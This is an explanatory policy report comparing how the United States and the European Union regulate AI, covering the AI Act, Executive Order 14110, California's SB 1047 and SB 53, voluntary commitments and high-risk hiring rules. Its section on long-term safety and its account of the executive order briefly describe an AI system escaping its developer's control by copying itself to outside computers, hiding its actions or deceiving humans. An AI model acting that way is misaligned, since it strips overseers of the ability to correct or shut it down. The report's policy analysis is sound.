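# AI Regulation in the United States and the European Union: General Approach, Privacy and Long-Term Safety

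## How the two systems make AI rules, and what long-term safety means

The European Union (EU) has one general statute on artificial intelligence (AI), the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages across the 27 member states. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the companies that make the most capable models. The United States has no general federal statute on AI. Its rules come from presidential orders, voluntary testing agreements between AI companies and a federal centre, older laws that existing agencies apply to AI, and a few state laws on the most powerful models.

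That was the position in December 2026, but the American side may change. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of AI bills in Congress that September. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before, but saw no quick way to pass a law. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could bring a federal standard, though they do not expect the elections to end the "patchwork" of state rules.

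State legislatures introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. Three state laws deal with the gravest risks: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and Illinois SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. In his signing statement, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, justified SB 53 partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

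The EU has one AI law, the AI Act, but its enforcement is divided. National authorities enforce most of the rules on particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. The AI Office enforces the rules for the general-purpose models that can underlie such software, and its enforcement powers are recent. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explained that the rules for these models applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only a year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market.

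### The instruments of EU law

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly. The same text applies in every member state, and national parliaments don't have to pass it again. A directive sets a result that every member state must reach, and each state writes its own law to reach it. The EU protects whistleblowers mainly through a directive, so an engineer who reports an AI company in Dublin relies on Irish legislation.

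Changing a regulation usually takes another regulation. For example, the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, in July 2026 to simplify how the AI Act works in practice.

The EU supplements its legislation with two softer instruments, guidelines and codes of practice. Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets a law. Companies pay attention to them because the Commission is also an enforcer, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means. Codes of practice give more operational detail. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that it is unclear what this means in practice. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is an attempt to clarify it. Thirteen independent experts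 wrote the code, with input from more than a thousand other participants.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool with which a company can show that it meets the Act's duties. Signing gives a company some predictability, since the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it and xAI only the chapter on safety and security, while Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way of proving that it does. CSET expects that even then the code will indicate how much rigour the regulator wants.

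### The instruments of American law

A federal statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress. The order instructs federal agencies, and it can place duties on private companies only where Congress has already granted that power. The next president can cancel it, as President Trump did with President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

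Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework for AI companies to give the government access to powerful models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for most of the testing and has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

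The government can act quickly and without anyone's consent where an older statute gives it the power. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Federal agencies can also write binding rules, but only within the powers a statute gives them. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, polices deceptive business practices whether or not a company uses AI.

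States may legislate on most matters unless federal law displaces state law, which is called preemption. A president normally cannot preempt state law by executive order alone. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove an AI preemption clause from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that relies instead on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal money.

### What long-term safety means

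Long-term safety here means protection against catastrophic harm from increasingly capable AI, including mass-casualty misuse and loss of human control. A model might guide someone with modest training through making a biological weapon, or find and exploit flaws in hospital or power grid software on a scale no human team could match. A system might also escape its developer's control, for example by copying itself to outside computers or hiding its actions, so that nobody can reliably correct it or shut it down.

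"Long-term" safety refers to the dangers that come with growing AI capabilities, some of which are close. CSIS traces the White House's renewed interest in safety to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Loss of control is more contested. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK Parliament's upper house, notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, it will become a significant risk. Some think it could threaten human existence if an AI system gained power over weapons or financial systems.

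Lawmakers have acted even though experts still disagree. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal all contain duties to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

Some AI harms already happen, such as a hiring tool marking down women or a chatbot leaking a patient's medical record. These harms usually have identifiable victims, who can complain, sue and sometimes win compensation, and a regulator can learn from one case before the next. Complaints, lawsuits and lessons from past cases do little against an engineered epidemic. The Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists features that make a risk systemic, and several of them explain the difference: the harm can outpace the response, set off chain reactions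 and be impossible to reverse, and a few people can cause it. Most of the useful work has to be done before such harm occurs.

### The basic vocabulary

Both systems apply their rules on grave risks to models, the trained programs on which companies build products. The EU defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently do many different tasks and fit into many products. The model behind a chatbot is an example, since another company may build the same model into a coding assistant or a tool for screening job applicants. Americans more often use the term *frontier model*, which means one of the most capable models of its time.

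*Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single calculations, such as multiplications, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is only a rough measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs is presumed to fall under the stricter rules, while in California a model automatically falls under that state's stricter rules above 10^26.

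*Systemic risk* is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The definition in *Article 3*, from the European Commission's online edition of the Act, covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread widely through products built on a model.

*Catastrophic risk*, SB 53's term, is narrower and comes with numbers. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few specific things:

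- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The two definitions cover different harms. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, SB 53's cyberattack clause, as worded, would seem not to apply, because humans supervised the model throughout. The EU's definition would easily cover the attack, since the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* treats a model that makes large attacks much easier for malicious people as a cyber risk. A campaign of mass political manipulation that killed nobody and destroyed no property could also be a systemic risk under the EU's definition, but it would not be a catastrophic risk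 under SB 53.

The broad term "systemic risk" also lets one law cover both catastrophes and everyday harms. *Recital 110*, one of the Act's introductory explanatory paragraphs, lists weapons, offensive hacking and self-replicating models alongside bias, discrimination and damage to privacy. One practical reason to cover them together is that the same model may screen job applicants and be one that could assist a bioterrorist. A provider that tests the model, documents it and protects it from theft helps reduce both dangers.

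The code does not give the two kinds of harm equal attention, though. Its signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Privacy and non-discrimination appear only among the examples they use to look for further risks. Other parts of EU law provide most of the protection in these areas, chiefly the AI Act's rules on particular uses and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. SB 53 does not combine the two kinds of harm, leaving the hiring tool to civil rights law and the medical record to privacy law.

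### Is Europe precautionary and America for innovation?

People often describe Europe as precautionary and America as favouring innovation. In law, precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before the evidence for it is complete. The law professor Anu Bradford drew a similar contrast in 2024, calling the American regime market-driven and the European one rights-oriented. Xiaotong Sun, in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, judges that "market-driven" still fits the United States at the federal level.

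The summary does fit federal policy. Trump's first AI order of 2025 was titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and a legislative plan the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 would bar states from regulating the development of AI models. Even the alarm over Mythos changed this policy only slightly. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", but the order issued in June was voluntary. The summary is also right that Europe's rules reach further. CSIS compared nine frameworks and concluded that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current American state law.

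The summary is weaker on Europe's motives. Article 1 of the Act (AGORA, *EU AI Act*, 2024) lists supporting innovation among the law's purposes, along with improving the single market and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the Act follows the standard template of European product-safety law, which defines the product, assigns responsibility for it, and requires checks before sale and reports of accidents. Europe has also not always chosen caution once the costs became clear. The AI Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. But the same lawmakers added a ban on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented, so the amendment did not only loosen the rules.

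The summary is least accurate for the American states. SB 53 is precautionary in the ordinary sense, because California's legislature imposed duties on developers before any AI catastrophe had occurred. The legislature wrote in its findings that "reasonable precaution" was needed against hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found that bill too burdensome at the time. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

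It is easy to exaggerate how far the states have overtaken Europe. The GW Regulatory Studies Center calls the American approach more onerous because a draft federal bill modelled on the state laws would require independent assessment, while the AI Act lets manufacturers declare their own conformity. But the bill concerns frontier models, whereas self-declaration belongs to the Act's rules on high-risk systems such as hiring software. For the most capable models, the better European comparison is the Code of Practice, which does call for independent evaluators, with exceptions. Illinois's law supports the Center's argument better than an unenacted bill does, because it makes annual independent audits compulsory from 2028, and the AI Act itself contains no such duty for general-purpose models.

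The state laws that passed are also deliberately modest. CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed and that those close to what leading companies already did became law. It doubts that the states simply copied the EU, because many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on both sides of the Atlantic. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began chairing a working group on the EU's code.

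## What was in force at the end of 2024

At the end of 2024, the Californian bill had failed and the EU's code was still a draft. Each side had one large legal text on AI. The EU had adopted the AI Act, but companies did not yet have to follow it. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 placed a duty on a few companies, but Trump revoked it three weeks later. The other measures were company promises and a treaty that nobody had ratified.

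### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The legal scholar Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU opted for binding rules. The proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring.

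The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Its duties depended on a system's intended purpose, and a model that can write a poem, debug a program or rank applicants has no single purpose. Most of the burden would have fallen on the company that turned such a model into hiring software, even if the fault lay in the model.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, according to the database European Sources Online. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so the Council's text was very unlikely to be a response to it. The governments had already added some provisions on general-purpose AI, but they left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk requirements would apply to it.

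The European Parliament settled its position in June 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. It wanted to impose duties directly on providers of "foundation models", its name for large models that others can build on. Providers would have had to look for and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy before putting a model on the market.

In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave foundation models to codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Two young European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had warned that binding rules would make it harder for them to compete with much richer American rivals.

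The three governments' argument was reasonable for everyday harms, since a model's effect on a job applicant depends heavily on how an employer uses it. It is much weaker for catastrophic harm. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, every product built on it may be able to do the same, and a small firm that rents the model can't inspect its training or remove the knowledge. Also, only the developer can test the model before anyone else has it.

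Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023. All providers of general-purpose models would have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The three governments got the codes they wanted, but as a way for providers to show that they complied with the law, not as a replacement for it.

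The Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty days after its publication.

### The AI Act's original timetable

When an EU regulation enters into force, it becomes part of EU law, but its duties may apply only later. The AI Act gave companies, national authorities and the bodies that write technical standards time to prepare. These were the main dates in the European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024):

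- **2 February 2025:** the general provisions and the bans on certain uses;
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for general-purpose models, the rules on supervisory bodies and most of the penalties;
- **2 August 2026:** most of the rest, including the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, and fines for providers of general-purpose models;
- **2 August 2027:** the duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices.

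No company had a duty under the Act on 31 December 2024. When OpenAI released the full version of its o1 reasoning model that month, the Act did not require the company to assess the model's risks, protect the model from theft or report an accident. This would not change in August 2025, because models already on the market had two further years to comply, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper.

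The AI Omnibus later changed the dates from which the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. The date for general-purpose models is still 2 August 2025 in the amended Article 113.

The Commission had already created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024. The experts writing the Code of Practice had published two drafts by the end of the year, but neither had legal effect.

### Executive Order 14110

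Congress had passed no general law on AI by the end of 2024, and its latest attempt at a general privacy law had failed. Colorado had passed a law on high-risk AI systems, but it was not due to apply until 2026. Federal policy on the most capable models was based on the executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023.

Most of the order told federal agencies to write guidance, studies and plans, on subjects from civil rights to the hiring of AI specialists, but Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to demand information from private companies. Biden's authority for this was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Trump had used the same law during the COVID-19 pandemic to control exports of medical goods and increase the production of critical supplies (Roll Call, *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, 2023).

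The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". In the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), this meant large, broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
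- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

Loss of control was therefore part of binding American policy almost two years before California wrote it into SB 53.

Companies had to tell the government about their training plans and about who held a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. They also had to describe how they protected the training and the weights, and to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the government had written guidance on such tests, the reports had to include whatever the company had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

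Section 4.2 required companies to report, but not to run any particular test or fix what they found. It also gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release, so a company could have reported an alarming ability in its model and released the model the next day.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order used training compute to decide who had to report. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised biology model can be dangerous without being large.

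Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Running constantly at that speed, it would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

#### One survey and a rule that never came

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that the developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information".

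There was still no permanent reporting system. The bureau proposed one in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, companies would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large computing cluster, that they planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A separate survey would have covered models trained on biological data.

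The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It also said that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". The duty therefore covered very little at the time, and the rule would have mattered mainly for the next generation of models. That is defensible if the aim is to warn the government early. The comment period ended in October 2024, and the bureau never issued a final rule.

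The legal basis was also open to challenge. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its text and history. It said Congress had meant the act for boosting production, stockpiling and obtaining physical goods, which had little to do with disclosures about AI models.

The bureau answered that the Act expressly lets the president collect information to study the industrial base. It argued that makers of military equipment were going to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know how many existed, whether they were reliable and how easily an enemy could tamper with them. That seems a fair defence of a reporting requirement, but it would have been a much weaker defence of a duty to make models safe, which may help explain why the order went no further.

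No court settled the matter. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 measures. A second order that week (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order.

### California's SB 1047

California came closer than Congress or the White House to a lasting law on catastrophic AI risk. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024), and both chambers passed the amended bill at the end of August.

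The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered some expensive modifications of those models. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
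- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training the model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The protocol would have had to state when the developer would do this, and the developer would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

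The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. A developer that had published its weights would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers, which addressed one fear of open-source developers. But the duty would not have covered copies that had been stolen or had escaped by themselves either. For those cases the bill relied on security beforehand and reports afterwards. It also required the operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of customers who were training or running such models.

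Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. These requirements would have gone well beyond Executive Order 14110, which only required companies to report what they knew.

Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

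#### Supporters and opponents

Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined Bengio in supporting the bill, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. A majority of Californians also supported it in a poll from a think tank that favours regulation. In that poll, 70% agreed that powerful AI "may be used for dangerous purposes", though agreeing with that does not mean endorsing the details of this bill.

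Anthropic (2024) was more hesitant. It told the governor in August that the legislature had adopted many of the changes it had asked for and left out many others. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter, arguing that AI regulation belonged to the federal government and that companies would leave California (Fortune, 2024). Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue (IAPP, *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*), but he was not willing to wait. The threat to leave was not very convincing, since the bill also applied to developers with headquarters outside the state.

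Other critics worried about the effect on open research. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which work on open-source software or AI, told Wiener that the definitions were vague and the compute thresholds would become obsolete. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in an open letter quoted by KQED.

Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 appealed to promises that AI companies had made. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024) cited the voluntary commitments at the White House as a sign that a national approach was under way. Wiener told KQED that the bill was "simply requiring" the safety testing to which the companies had publicly committed.

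The bill went further than Wiener suggested. The companies had promised to test their models, but they had not agreed to annual audits, court penalties or a ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. Still, his argument exposed a weakness in the Chamber's case. A legal duty to test would add little burden for companies that were going to test anyway, and voluntary commitments were a poor substitute for a law if companies were not going to test.

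#### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to the bill's design but agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about where AI was heading.

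Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Wiener's reply is a little unfair, because a law can both miss dangerous small models and burden harmless uses of large ones.

Newsom made a good point about small models. SB 1047 had no equivalent of the lower compute threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models. The bill would have let a state agency change its compute threshold starting in 2027, but it fixed the $100 million minimum cost in law, so regulators could not have extended it to a dangerous model that cost less.

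His point about settings is less persuasive for long-term safety. It suits a hiring tool, where the danger depends on the decision an employer hands to the software. But someone planning a biological attack could use the same general chatbot that other people use for recipes. That risk depends much more on the model's abilities than on where a company deploys it.

Newsom also cited federal work, including guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, as an example of the evidence-based approach he preferred. The institute continued under a new name, but Biden's order was revoked less than four months after the veto. Newsom enlisted outside experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop what he called workable guardrails. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a lighter law.

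### Voluntary commitments

Both camps cited the voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House in July 2023. The companies agreed, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights and to share information about risks. By October, 15 companies had made the commitments, according to the White House (2023).

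Executive Order 14110 required companies to report their test results, but their promise to carry out tests remained voluntary, so Roll Call overstated the order's effect when it wrote that the order "codifies" these commitments. The AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in August 2024, were also voluntary.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first, including the leading American developers, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

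The promise was worded as strictly as SB 1047's ban on release, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and no regulator or court could enforce the promise. The frameworks were not due until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the end of 2024, while several other signatories had not.

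The commitments still mattered for later law, because they made it normal for a leading developer to have a written safety framework.

### The Council of Europe convention

On 5 September 2024, the United States and the EU signed an international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU.

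Countries that join must ensure that public authorities using AI respect human rights, and must have ways to assess and reduce AI's risks to rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. For private companies, each country may apply the treaty's rules directly or choose other measures that serve the same purpose. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

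The convention could help slightly with long-term safety through its general duty to manage risk, but it has no compute thresholds, required tests or special rules for the most capable models. It needed five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and had none at the end of 2024. A signature showed that a government approved of the text but placed no obligations on AI companies.

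### The position on 31 December 2024

| Instrument | Legal status | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Binding until Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | A few companies had to report training plans, security and test results |
| Quarterly reporting rule (US) | Proposal only | None |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | Enacted, applicable from 2 August 2025 | None yet |
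| AI Act, bans and high-risk uses (EU) | Enacted, applicable in stages from 2 February 2025 | None yet |
| SB 1047 (California) | Failed, after Newsom's veto | None |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary | Promises to test models and protect weights |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Promises to publish safety frameworks and hold back models with intolerable risks |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed, with no ratifications | None |

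At the end of 2024, the EU and the United States had almost no binding law on long-term AI safety. Laws against biological weapons and computer crime applied to people who misused AI, and the GDPR applied to the personal data that developers collected, but no law in either place required developers to test a model for catastrophic risks or to hold back one that was too dangerous. The only binding duty written for such risks was an American reporting requirement. The EU's position was still stronger, because its duties for the most capable models were already in a statute with a starting date, while the American requirement depended on who was president.

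## Rules on particular uses of AI

By December 2026, companies had to obey the AI Act's bans and transparency duties. The duties for high-risk systems, which take up much of the law, did not yet apply because the AI Omnibus had postponed them.

### The AI Act's categories

The Act's rules on uses divide AI systems into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Main rule | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, manipulation of vulnerable people, emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use the system for this | 2 February 2025 |
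| High-risk systems | Hiring tools, exam marking, some medical devices | Duties before and after sale | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfake generators | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, or label the content | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | Almost no duties | None |

Some of the bans have exceptions. Police may not normally use live facial recognition in public places, for instance, but a member state can allow it for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child.

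A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is on the Act's own list. *Patchwork vs Framework*, by Bowen and Lölfing, summarises the listed uses as biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a minor task, such as converting CVs to a standard format, but not if it profiles people.

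The groups can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also tell them it is a machine. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### A hiring tool under the high-risk rules

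Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for warehouse work. The Act lists this use as high-risk, so from December 2027 the company will have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems before it can sell a new tool of this kind.

**Risk management.** The company must look for ways the tool could harm people's health, safety or rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the warehouse ranking to choose managers. It must reduce these risks, test the tool, and repeat this process for as long as the tool is in use.

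**Data quality.** The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. If a warehouse has mostly hired young men, a hiring tool trained on its records may learn to mark down people who don't resemble them. Checking for ethnic bias may require data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects especially strictly. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets companies use such data for this purpose only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

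**Records.** The company must write technical documentation and build the tool to log its operation automatically. The employer must normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If a rejected applicant complains, an inspector can then check which version of the tool ranked the application.

**Human oversight.** A recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, ignore its ranking and stop using it. The employer must assign oversight to someone with the right training and authority. Oversight may not help much if the recruiter has 400 applications and opens only the top 20, since nobody will notice a good candidate ranked 300th.

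**Conformity assessment.** The company checks that it has met the requirements, signs a declaration, puts the European CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. The Lyon company decides for itself whether its tool can go on the market, although Bowen and Lölfing describe the EU's categories as "gates on market access". An authority can later demand the documents and take the tool off the market.

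The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

### The AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus postponed the Lyon company's duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards explaining how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise companies were not ready on time. The Commission first proposed tying the starting date to the standards being ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead so that companies can plan, but companies may again have to comply before the standards are finished.

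The Omnibus delay also gives companies another 16 months to qualify for an exemption similar to one in the original Act. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. If the Lyon company launches its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

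In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, also wanted to pause the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions attacked the wider package of digital reforms as a historic rollback of digital rights. The EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but were concerned about postponing the main protections.

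The lack of standards was a good reason to delay the more technical duties, such as those on accuracy and data quality, but not the duty to tell applicants that software had ranked them, since an employer can do that without a technical standard.

The Omnibus also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material and those that make realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A provider breaks the rules if it designs a system to make such material, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks them only by deliberately using a system to make the material.

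### American agencies and older laws

In the United States, the rules for an AI product depend mostly on which existing law covers it. Medical devices have some of the strictest rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and many devices need the agency's permission before sale.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA reviewed a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, in which the program correctly identified 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The agency could therefore judge how well the program performed one narrow task on the kind of patients who would use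 it.

AI software often changes after release, which causes a problem for a regulator that has approved one version. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a company's plan for future changes, so the company doesn't need new permission for updates the plan covers.

Bowen and Lölfing argue that American regulators mostly act after a product is on sale, whereas the EU acts before. That is true of most AI products, but IDx-DR had to pass an outside review before it could be sold in the United States. The Lyon hiring tool will not need an outside review in Europe.

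The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In December 2023, it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters, without having properly tested its accuracy. The FTC acted only after the system had harmed customers. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use the technology for security or surveillance for five years.

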